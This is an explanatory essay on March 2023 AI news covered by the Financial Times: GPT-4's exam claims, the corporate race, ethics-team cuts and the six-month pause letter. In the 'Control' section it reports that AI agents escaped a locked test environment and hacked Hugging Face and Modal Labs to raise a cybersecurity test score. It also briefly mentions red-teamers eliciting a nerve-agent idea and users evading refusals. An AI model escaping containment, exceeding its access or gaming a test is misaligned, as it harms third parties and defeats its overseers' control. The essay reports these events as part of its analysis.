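# The Financial Times and AI in March 2023: GPT-4 and the pause letter

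## GPT-4 and the claim of human-level performance

The Financial Times (FT) is a British daily newspaper of business and finance. It has appeared in London since 1888 and has belonged to the Japanese media group Nikkei since 2015. Many of its readers work in banking, company management or government, where they buy technology, invest in it or regulate it. In March 2023 its reporters had an unusual amount of artificial intelligence (AI) news to cover: a new program called GPT-4, a contest between Microsoft, OpenAI and Google to sell AI products, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and a British government paper on regulation. In 2024 the FT made an agreement with OpenAI that brings the paper's summaries, quotes and links into ChatGPT, as Mealey's reported in *British Publication Financial Times Partners With OpenAI*.

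All four stories involve large language models, which are programs that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A program that does this well enough can answer questions, summarise documents and write essays or computer code, since each of these amounts to continuing a text sensibly. In November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, which let people use such a model through a chat window. It was a sensation, and by March there was news almost every week. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* described the race that followed ChatGPT's release, in which Google and the Chinese company Baidu announced their own chatbots and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, built one into its search engine.

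- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 16 March: Microsoft presents AI features for its Office software.
- 21 March: Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to the public.
- 29 March: the UK government publishes its white paper on AI, in the same week as the pause letter.

### The release of 14 March

GPT-4 takes in text and images and produces text. At first the public could give it only text, while OpenAI tested image input with a single partner as a research preview. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month paid version of ChatGPT, could use GPT-4 immediately, up to a cap. Software developers could join a waiting list to connect their own programs to the model. OpenAI charged them 3 cents per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and 6 cents per thousand it produced. The standard version could handle 8,192 tokens at a time, and a larger version, with limited access, could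 handle about 50 pages of text.

The FT reported that the model was already in other companies' apps, including those of Duolingo, the language-learning company, and Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, according to Information Age's *OpenAI releases large language model upgrade GPT-4*. This business angle was useful because it included paying customers in the first day's coverage. Reuters' *Microsoft-backed OpenAI starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023) instead described "human-like technology" that was about to proliferate. In *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, written for Fortune, Guzman (2023) covered both the exam results and the weaknesses that the model shared with its predecessors.

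OpenAI spent six months before the release trying to make GPT-4 safer and more accurate. It had more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, try to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and used their findings as training material. Murgia (2023) reported on these testers in *OpenAI's red team*, which the FT published a month after the launch. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, said he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. OpenAI also used copies of GPT-4 to grade the model's answers against written rules, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The company acknowledged that users could still get round the refusals with cleverly worded prompts.

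### What OpenAI meant by the phrase

The claim that made headlines appears in the abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but says it "exhibits human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so the claim is about scores on some tests, and OpenAI expressly did not extend it to work. OpenAI set no threshold for "human-level", but in practice it meant that GPT-4's marks fell well within the range of people who take the same exams, often near the top.

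OpenAI took the questions from recent public papers and from practice editions it bought. It gave the model both multiple-choice questions and questions that needed written answers, and combined the marks by each exam's published method. It then estimated the share of human candidates GPT-4 had beaten. Some of OpenAI's results are below. The SAT is an American university entrance test, AP exams are subject tests for secondary-school pupils with grades from 1 to 5, and the GRE is a test for entry to graduate school. Codeforces and Leetcode are websites with programming problems.

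| Exam | GPT-4 (percentile) | GPT-3.5 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| SAT reading and writing | 710 of 800 (about 93rd) | 670 of 800 (about 87th) |
| SAT maths | 700 of 800 (about 89th) | 590 of 800 (about 70th) |
| AP Biology | 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
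| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| Leetcode, hard problems | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

OpenAI gave percentiles for 26 exams. On 20 of them, even the bottom of GPT-4's range is above the median human candidate, so "human-level" is a fair description of its performance on those exams. GPT-4 did poorly on the exceptions, which tested essay writing about literature and language, or programming and mathematics problems that take some ingenuity. On the English exams, it did no better than GPT-3.5.

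In *Evolution not revolution*, Marcel Scharth (2023) of the University of Sydney Business School judged GPT-4 notable but not groundbreaking. In the version published by The Conversation, he pointed to English and art history as exams on which it did not improve on GPT-3.5. English is the better example, because GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in art history.

### What an exam score measures

Examiners cannot watch a law graduate practise for five years before granting a licence, so they set twelve hours of questions instead. They rely on the fact that a person who can answer these questions can usually do much else that the exam doesn't test. It is far from obvious that the same is true of a language model.

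Some of OpenAI's own results suggest that the claim of human-level performance is weak. GPT-4 scored 60 of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics competition for American secondary schools, but 30 of 150 on the AMC 10, the version for younger pupils. That pattern would be unusual in a student. OpenAI also noted that GPT-4 made simple reasoning errors that "do not seem to comport with competence across so many domains". One of its examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the surname of an American rock singer named Elvis who is the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, whose father was not an actor. The correct answer was Perkins.

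*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) gives further reasons for doubt about the bar exam. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, tests general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which are not part of a lawyer's daily work. People take the exam closed-book, but a model trained on a huge body of text is in effect taking it open-book.

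Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also ran the multiple-choice half under two sets of instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given a carefully built prompt that included sample questions and answers. He estimated that these scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test takers. GPT-4's score therefore depends a good deal on how it is prompted, whereas a few worked examples would hardly move a human candidate's rank that far.

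Heather Frase, an outside tester and researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, made a similar distinction between tests and use. She had examined whether GPT-4 could help criminals, and CSET recounts that she told the FT that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She was talking about risks, but the remark also applies to abilities.

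The exams are still useful evidence, but they are much better for comparing two models than for comparing a model with a person, because the doubts about what the questions measure apply equally to both models. The improvement in one generation was large. GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade in AP Calculus and GPT-4 got the second highest, and OpenAI did no special training for the exams.

### Whether the model had seen the questions

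Passing an exam proves little about a language model if the questions were in its training data. This is a constant risk because developers train models on text from the internet, where old exam questions circulate with their answers.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. A minority had, so for each exam the company scored the model again without them and published the lower of the two results. Overlap was also less likely because most of the training data ended in September 2021, and the practice exams that OpenAI bought were 2022 and 2023 editions. Still, a new edition can reprint an old question, and a search for a question may miss a paraphrase of it. The company also found that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known set of test problems, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it left that test out of its results. Such accidents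 are hard to rule out when the data are so large.

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check. The company withheld GPT-4's size, design, hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The technical report's most quantitative passage describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c. Here C is the amount of computing, a and b are constants estimated from the smaller models, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The prediction was accurate, although the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. But even here, the graph sets GPT-4's own computing to 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computing GPT-4 used.

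Critics noticed the lack of disclosure at once. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who wrote that the paper's 98 pages proudly disclosed "*nothing*" about the contents of the training set. OpenAI promised further details to selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific openness. Everyone else had to take the company's word that the exam scores were accurate and that exam questions in the training data had not inflated them.

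### The 90th percentile

The bar exam score was the most widely repeated, and outsiders have examined it more closely than any other. OpenAI did not run this test alone. LawNext (2023) reported that the legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had worked on it with Casetext, whose legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4. Casetext therefore had a commercial interest in the result, but when Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half he got almost the same figure, 75.6% correct against 75.7%.

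Martínez disputed the percentile. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. Katz and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that a chart from a recent sitting would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. Martínez found charts from Illinois, which ran a similar exam until 2019, and the one for February 2019 places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But February is when people who failed in July try again. In the Illinois sitting of February 2021, for instance, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

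He then tried to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only. Their individual scores aren't published, so he estimated the distribution from public figures. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. To estimate the standard deviation, he assumed a normal distribution and used the formula σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is New York's pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the z-score corresponding to the share of candidates who fail. GPT-4's score of 298 is only about ten points above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

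GPT-4's percentile drops again when it is compared only with people who passed. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the remaining 69 in every hundred, 31 scored lower than GPT-4, or 45%. Martínez gives 48% in his abstract and 45% in his results; 48 is his table's value for a score of 300. On the essays alone, GPT-4 is at the 42nd percentile of first-timers and the 15th of those who passed.

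The essay marks may be too high or too low. The graders were lawyers with no training as bar examiners. They used no official marking scheme and instead compared GPT-4's essays with model answers from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. At first, the graders also knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

Martínez's estimates have weaknesses too. He had to assume that scores follow a bell curve, and he combined a national average with one state's pass rate. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers reject his conclusion. There is probably no single correct percentile, because it depends on which test takers GPT-4 is compared with. Still, the 90th percentile holds only against a group made up largely of people who had already failed once, even though OpenAI had described its estimates as conservative.

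The pass itself is better supported. Fast Company Middle East gives the pass marks as 260 to 272, depending on the state, so graders would have had to overmark the essays by more than 26 points out of 200 before GPT-4 failed in any of those states. California sets its own exam, and Daily Journal's *GPT-4 AI model passes Uniform Bar Exam, researchers say* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had barely passed the essays and would have failed there. The large improvement over GPT-3.5 also remains after the correction, since Martínez's method puts the older model at the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers.

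### The case for more than exams

The boldest argument on the other side came from Microsoft's research division that same month. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported on an early version of GPT-4 that they tested while OpenAI was still developing it. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means a machine that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. The researchers gave the model new and difficult tasks, rather than old exam papers, in mathematics, programming, vision, medicine, law and psychology. Without special prompting, its performance was "strikingly close to human-level" in all of them, they found. They placed GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM in a new group of models that show more general intelligence than earlier AI.

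This partly answers two of the objections above. A model can't have memorised the answer to a newly invented task, and competence across so many fields is harder to dismiss as mere skill at exams. But whether a task is new to a model depends on its training data, which OpenAI kept secret. The researchers also worked for OpenAI's largest backer and tested a version that the public never had. They qualified their own claim, too, calling GPT-4's abilities "only a first step" towards a series of increasingly intelligent systems, as Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 shows human-level performance* (2023) reported.

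## The race between Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Competing companies are in a race when each releases a product sooner than it would if it were alone, because it expects its rivals to do the same. Waiting gives testers time to find more errors, but customers may settle with another company in the meantime. That risk grows when a rival is about to launch, so the best release date moves forward. The rival's managers make the same calculation, and both companies can end up launching products that they would rather have tested for longer.

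There is some evidence from early 2023 that companies moved dates because of rivals and that managers overrode objections from their own staff to save time, although it is stronger for some products than for others. Such decisions are better evidence of a race than fast launches alone, since several companies may launch at once simply because the technology has become good enough.

### Search

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a multi-year investment of $10 billion in OpenAI. On 7 February it presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions in paragraphs as well as with links.

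This threatened Google's income from search advertising. Advertisers usually pay when somebody clicks on their ad, and a person who has just read a complete answer has less reason to click on anything. In *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, Liedtke (2023) pointed out that Google's search engine is the foundation for the advertising that generates most of its profits. Microsoft risked less by experimenting, because Bing had only 9% of the search market, according to The Journal (2023).

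The Journal also relayed reports that Google had declared ChatGPT's success a "code red" and reassigned teams to respond quickly. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft's event. The timing was probably a response to Microsoft, since Google had nothing ready for the public to use. Soon afterwards, Bard gave a wrong answer about a scientific milestone in a presentation meant to demonstrate its abilities. The mistake contributed to a fall of nearly 8% in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

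Microsoft also had trouble with its Bing chatbot. Liedtke recounts that it compared an Associated Press journalist to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to get a divorce. Microsoft then limited how much people could interact with it. A longer private test might well have revealed the problem before the public found it.

### The launches of March

On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Google announced AI features for Workspace, its set of office programs. According to Google's list, reproduced in Startup Daily, the software would draft and summarise emails in Gmail, write and proofread text in Docs, and generate images, audio and video for Slides. Hadero (2023) reported in *Microsoft is adding an A.I. Copilot to its office software* that Google planned to give the features to "trusted testers" during the year.

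The next day, the FT reported that the accounting and consulting firm PwC would let 4,000 of its lawyers experiment with a chatbot from Harvey, a start-up that had built its software on GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *PwC to experiment with chatbots to speed up work of its lawyers* (2023). PwC (2023) listed contract analysis, regulatory compliance and due diligence (checks on a company before a deal) among the uses. It said that its own professionals would review everything Harvey produced, and that AI would not give legal advice to clients. PwC also advertised that none of the other "Big Four" accounting firms had access to Harvey, so the buyers of AI were also competing to be early. OpenAI stood to gain both as the supplier of GPT-4 and as an investor, because its start-up fund had backed Harvey.

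On 16 March Microsoft presented Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and its other office programs. Copilot could draft a document, summarise a long email or an online meeting in progress, or carry out a spreadsheet calculation described in plain words. A feature called Business Chat combined information from several programs. A manager could ask it to tell the team about a change in product strategy, and it would write the message from that morning's emails, meetings and chats. Copilot ran partly on GPT-4 and partly on the older GPT-3.5.

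The Financial Times' *Microsoft to add AI co-pilot to its Office software suite* (2023) said under its headline that Microsoft hoped to "steal a march" on Google, Baidu and Adobe in commercialising the tool. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% on the news, the Cyprus Mail reported, although Google had shown similar features two days earlier and only about 20 companies could try Copilot. Jon Friedman, a Microsoft vice president, said the company was testing it with a few customers first because language models are "very confident, and they get things wrong". Copilot's live summary of his interview had "tiring" instead of "tiering" in a sentence about prices.

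Google opened Bard to a wider public on 21 March through a waiting list in the United States and the United Kingdom. Until then, only Google's chosen testers had used it. The company limited how much each person could interact with Bard, kept it on a separate site from the search engine, and added a search box so that users could check the answers. According to Liedtke, Google was cautious because billions of people relied on its search engine, and a badly behaved chatbot could damage both its reputation and its advertising business.

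In office software, Microsoft and Google were much quicker to announce AI products than to release them. Microsoft presented Copilot in March 2023 but did not roll it out until November, at $30 per user per month, according to Kahn (2024), in *Microsoft introduces AI agents and updates to Copilot 365 apps*. Many large companies adopted it, but some chief information officers complained that their employees had not found uses that justified the price, and a few companies dropped it.

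### Cuts to responsible-AI teams

On 29 March the FT reported that five technology companies had cut staff from their responsible-AI teams, which check AI products for ethical and safety problems before and after release. Bove (2023) collected replies from several of the companies in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, and Information Age summarised the FT's findings in *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*.

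| Company | What it cut | Its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its whole ethics and society team, fewer than 10 people by its own count | Hundreds of employees still work on responsible AI |
| Meta | Its responsible innovation team of around two dozen, in September 2022 | Most members moved to product teams |
| Google | An unknown number of people, among 12,000 job cuts | The claims are inaccurate, and investment continues |
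| Amazon | The ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service, in March 2023 | No immediate reply |
| Twitter | Its ethical AI team, in November 2022 | No comment |

The cuts affected dozens of people, a tiny share of the tens of thousands these companies laid off in the same period. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the FT that the number was still shocking when companies arguably needed more such staff than ever.

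Some of the cuts are weak evidence of a race. Meta closed its team in September 2022 and Twitter closed its own in early November, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so competition over chatbots can't explain either decision. Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, was dismissing much of the workforce anyway. Google disputed the story and gave no numbers, so its case provides little evidence either way.

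The evidence about Microsoft is much stronger. Bove describes a leaked recording in which Microsoft executives told members of the ethics team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing the whole company to put OpenAI's technology into its products as quickly as possible. The executives also said that calls to slow down were unwelcome. This is direct evidence that managers put speed ahead of their own specialists' concerns.

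The FT dated the closure of the responsible AI team to January, but Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that Microsoft told the remaining members about it on 6 March, ten days before it presented Copilot. The company had shrunk the team about five months earlier, so "fewer than 10" counts only the people who were left. One employee told Platformer that the decision exposed both the business and "human beings to risk".

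Microsoft and Meta answered that such specialists work better inside product teams. They may be right, since specialists who sit with the engineers can raise a problem before the product is finished. But those specialists probably report to a manager whose job is to ship the product. Microsoft kept an Office of Responsible AI to set general policy, but according to Bove the company no longer had a central team of ethicists dedicated to studying possible harms.

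### Haste and restraint

The three companies also showed restraint, which suggests that being first was not their only concern. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, while other companies were announcing products. Google admitted people to Bard gradually, and Microsoft tested Copilot for months.

However, a company can test a product for six months and still release it earlier than it would have without rivals, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what date it would have chosen alone. Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because Alphabet's shares had fallen after one public mistake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told ABC that other developers would not adopt some of the safety limits that OpenAI used. A company that believes this has a reason to stay ahead, even if it would prefer everyone to go more slowly.

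The word "race" best fits search, where Google timed an announcement to come before Microsoft's and Microsoft had to restrict a chatbot it had just released. The word also fits the pressure inside Microsoft to put OpenAI's models into products. The evidence of a race is weaker for GPT-4 itself. The pause letter's phrase, an "out-of-control race", leaves out the steps all three companies took to slow down.

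### Goldman Sachs's forecast

Investors were also hearing large estimates of what the technology might be worth. One that soon became famous came from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, who wrote on 26 March that generative AI, which produces text or images, could raise global GDP by 7% and expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation.

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used a database of the tasks in more than 900 American occupations. They judged that AI could take over 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task, while analysing the cost of medical care in all American hospitals is level 6. They weighted the tasks in each occupation by importance and complexity, and assumed that AI could not automate jobs that people do largely outdoors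 or with their hands. They estimated that AI could do about a quarter of the work in America and 18% worldwide. The American share was 46% in office administration and 44% in law, but only 6% in construction.

The 300 million figure adds up parts of jobs, so it is not a forecast that 300 million people will be out of work. In the economists' main scenario for the United States, AI replaces 7% of workers, helps 63% with part of their work and leaves 30% unaffected. The economists chose the cutoffs for these groups themselves, counting a job as likely to disappear if AI could do at least half of it.

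To estimate the effect on GDP from the effect on tasks, the economists assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive, and that the workers AI helped would produce more. On those assumptions, American labour productivity, which had recently grown by about 1.5% a year, would grow by about 1.5 percentage points more each year for a decade. They extended the calculation to other countries and arrived at the total gain of 7%, or almost $7 trillion, after ten years.

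The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI could manage only level 2 tasks, the boost to American productivity growth would shrink to 0.3 points a year, while at level 6 it would rise to 2.9 points. If the gains took twenty years to arrive instead of ten, the annual boost would be about half as large. Hatzius and colleagues considered the findings so uncertain that they left them out of the bank's baseline forecasts.

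Productivity data for 2026 can't yet test the forecast, because its ten-year period begins only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. Businesses reached that point with the electric motor and the personal computer about twenty years after each was invented. In a later forecast, Goldman Sachs expected AI to start measurably affecting American GDP in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034. On that timetable, a good or bad year for productivity in 2026 would mostly reflect other causes. The 2023 forecast was much higher, at 1.5 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one describes the decade after widespread adoption.

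### The partnership and Google in 2026

According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), Microsoft's bet on OpenAI brought it $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total. That was more than Microsoft earned from search and advertising, the business the new Bing was meant to expand.

Microsoft and OpenAI are less close than they were. They had become competitors by October 2025, when Bloomberg's *Microsoft Folds AI Service Into Office in Bid to Take on ChatGPT* (2025) described Microsoft's plan to win consumers from its partner. Their latest agreement dates from 27 April 2026 (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says that it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but that OpenAI may now license them to others and sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's new products still come first to Azure,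 Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, but Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI have both found other partners. Microsoft has added Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to parts of Copilot (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). Amazon said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, compared with the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested.

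Google renamed Bard to Gemini and still competes with ChatGPT. It has also become one of OpenAI's suppliers. According to Directions on Microsoft, OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud.

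## The call for a six-month pause

The pause letter was an attempt to stop the race by agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published it and collected the signatures. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), leads the institute.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly.

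During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit the labs' compliance. The rules would have to ensure that a system was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, fund safety research and make companies liable for harm.

The signatories did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. The obvious method is to track computing power, since training a large model takes many specialised chips, but governments had not yet built a system for doing so. The signatories also left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. If power means ability, a company can't measure it until it has at least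 partly trained the model. If it means the amount of computing used in training, only OpenAI knew the limit, because it had kept the amount for GPT-4 secret.

The FT reported the letter on 29 March, and The Irish Times' *Elon Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’* is a licensed copy of that report. According to its opening sentence, Musk and more than 1,000 others wanted a six-month pause in the "development" of advanced AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT. The letter's request was narrower. Development includes correcting a model's errors, adding safeguards and building products on it. The signatories wanted more work on accuracy and safety, and they expressly ruled out "a pause on AI development in general". Microsoft could have continued work on Copilot, and Google on Bard, as long as neither trained a model more powerful than GPT-4.

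A reader who stopped at the first sentence of the FT's article could easily have thought that the signatories wanted to freeze work on products already in use. The article quoted the exact request in its fifth paragraph.

### Dates and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March, a week before the FT's report. The institute had shown it to journalists who agreed not to publish before a set time. During this embargo, Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list of signatories. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Pranksters also signed as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

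The FT also had to correct its report. A later version, which Today in the Markets reposted as *Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’ on advanced AI systems*, ends with a note that the institute had removed Noam Shazeer, a founder of the chatbot company Character.ai, from the list of signatories. The earlier version in the Irish Times still lists the company's founder as a signatory. The FT gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether Shazeer ever signed.

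By the FT's count, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter within hours. It had 27,565 signatures on 5 May, more than 30,000 in September, and 31,810 by August 2026, so most people signed in the first few weeks. The genuine signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and several employees of Google's AI lab DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute also listed Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel Prizes the following year. None of the first 1,000 signatories identified themselves as an OpenAI employee.

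### The argument

The case for the pause comes down to five claims:

- AI systems that can compete with people at general tasks pose profound risks.
- Nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control them.
- Competition keeps companies from taking enough care.
- A pause would give labs and outside experts time to agree on audited safety rules.
- Such a pause is feasible.

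A person can accept some of these and reject others, and many of the critics did.

### Present and future harms

The institute supported its claim about risk with academic research and warnings from the heads of AI labs. Better support came in May 2023, when Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement (Goudarzi, 2023). They wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies rarely warn that their own products might cause human extinction, although such a warning also advertises how powerful the products are.

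The evidence that AI was already becoming "human-competitive" was weaker. The institute cited only OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's *Sparks* paper, so the doubts about exam scores and undisclosed training data apply here too.

Some of the harshest criticism came from researchers whom the institute had cited. The first work in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. On 31 March they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling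 for AI pause that cited their research*. They blamed harm on the people and companies that deploy the systems, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

The institute acknowledged present harms. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, added bias, discrimination and environmental damage. But the critics have a strong point about the remedy. If a company is using a biased model to screen job applicants, a pause in training larger models does nothing for those applicants. Audits and liability rules might help them, and governments can introduce both without a pause.

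### Control

Simeon Campos, who ran the AI safety start-up SaferAI, said he signed because of the lack of control over AI systems. He told Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, that even the inventors did not know exactly how their systems worked, what the systems could do or how to limit their behaviour. Microsoft's trouble with its Bing chatbot was a recent example of the problem.

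OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 refused forbidden requests far more often than its predecessor, but users could still get round the refusals, and "reliably" is a high standard.

In July 2026 OpenAI provided much stronger evidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nothing comparable happened with GPT-4, and the talk of uncontrollable "digital minds" was premature for the products that existed in 2023. But the signatories wanted to stop the training of GPT-4's successors, and their worry has held up well for those later systems.

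### Competition and self-interest

The pressure inside Microsoft to ship OpenAI's models is good evidence that competition can make companies less careful. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom", though he was not a neutral source and did not name any of them.

Competition also gave some people a motive to sign. The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly restrain OpenAI while other companies, including some of the signatories' own, caught up. The clearest example is Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and left in 2018, and whose foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. He registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about three weeks before the letter became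 public, and announced it in July. His competing interest makes him a poor advocate for a pause, but it doesn't refute the argument for one. Bengio and Russell were university professors, and thousands of other signatories weren't selling chatbots.

John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, weighed such motives in a column that week, of which The Irish Times' *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* is a licensed copy. He separated three strands in the controversy:

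- **Moral panic.** Thornhill found this the easiest to dismiss, because it accompanies almost every new technology. Church elders had opposed even Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod.
- **Commercial interest.** OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit lab, switched in 2019 to a structure that allowed limited profits, and became more secretive as Microsoft invested. Some of its critics were rivals who would gain if it slowed down.
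- **Serious expert concern.** Thornhill considered this the most important strand. Many people who knew the latest research well were worried about its speed and direction, and the cuts to ethics teams made their worries worse.

He also mentioned the possible benefits, including Goldman Sachs's growth forecast, and he didn't endorse the six-month pause. He wanted independent bodies of experts that could inspect the companies' algorithms and limit their use. Unlike the pause, this would deal with models already on sale. It might still miss dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

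The companies have since supported part of Thornhill's proposal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices, and Altman said he would commit to similar oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But evaluators invited by a company have no power to restrict what it sells.

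### What six months could achieve

The institute hoped to use the pause to design safety standards, train auditors, monitor hardware and plan new public bodies. That is a lot to do in six months, which is how long OpenAI spent on the safety of GPT-4 alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has worked on AI safety since 2001, refused to sign for a related reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the signatories understated the danger and were "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to bomb an illegal data centre if necessary to enforce the ban. If he is right that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably kill everyone, a short delay achieves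 little. People who put the risk much lower could see his proposal as more dangerous than the AI it is meant to prevent.

The institute did ask for *at least* six months, and one successful agreement might have made a longer one easier. By September 2023 Tegmark had dropped the fixed period. He told the Guardian that developers should not make models more powerful until the models could meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause". This avoids an arbitrary end date, but it requires companies to agree on the rules while they are still racing, which the original pause was meant to prevent.

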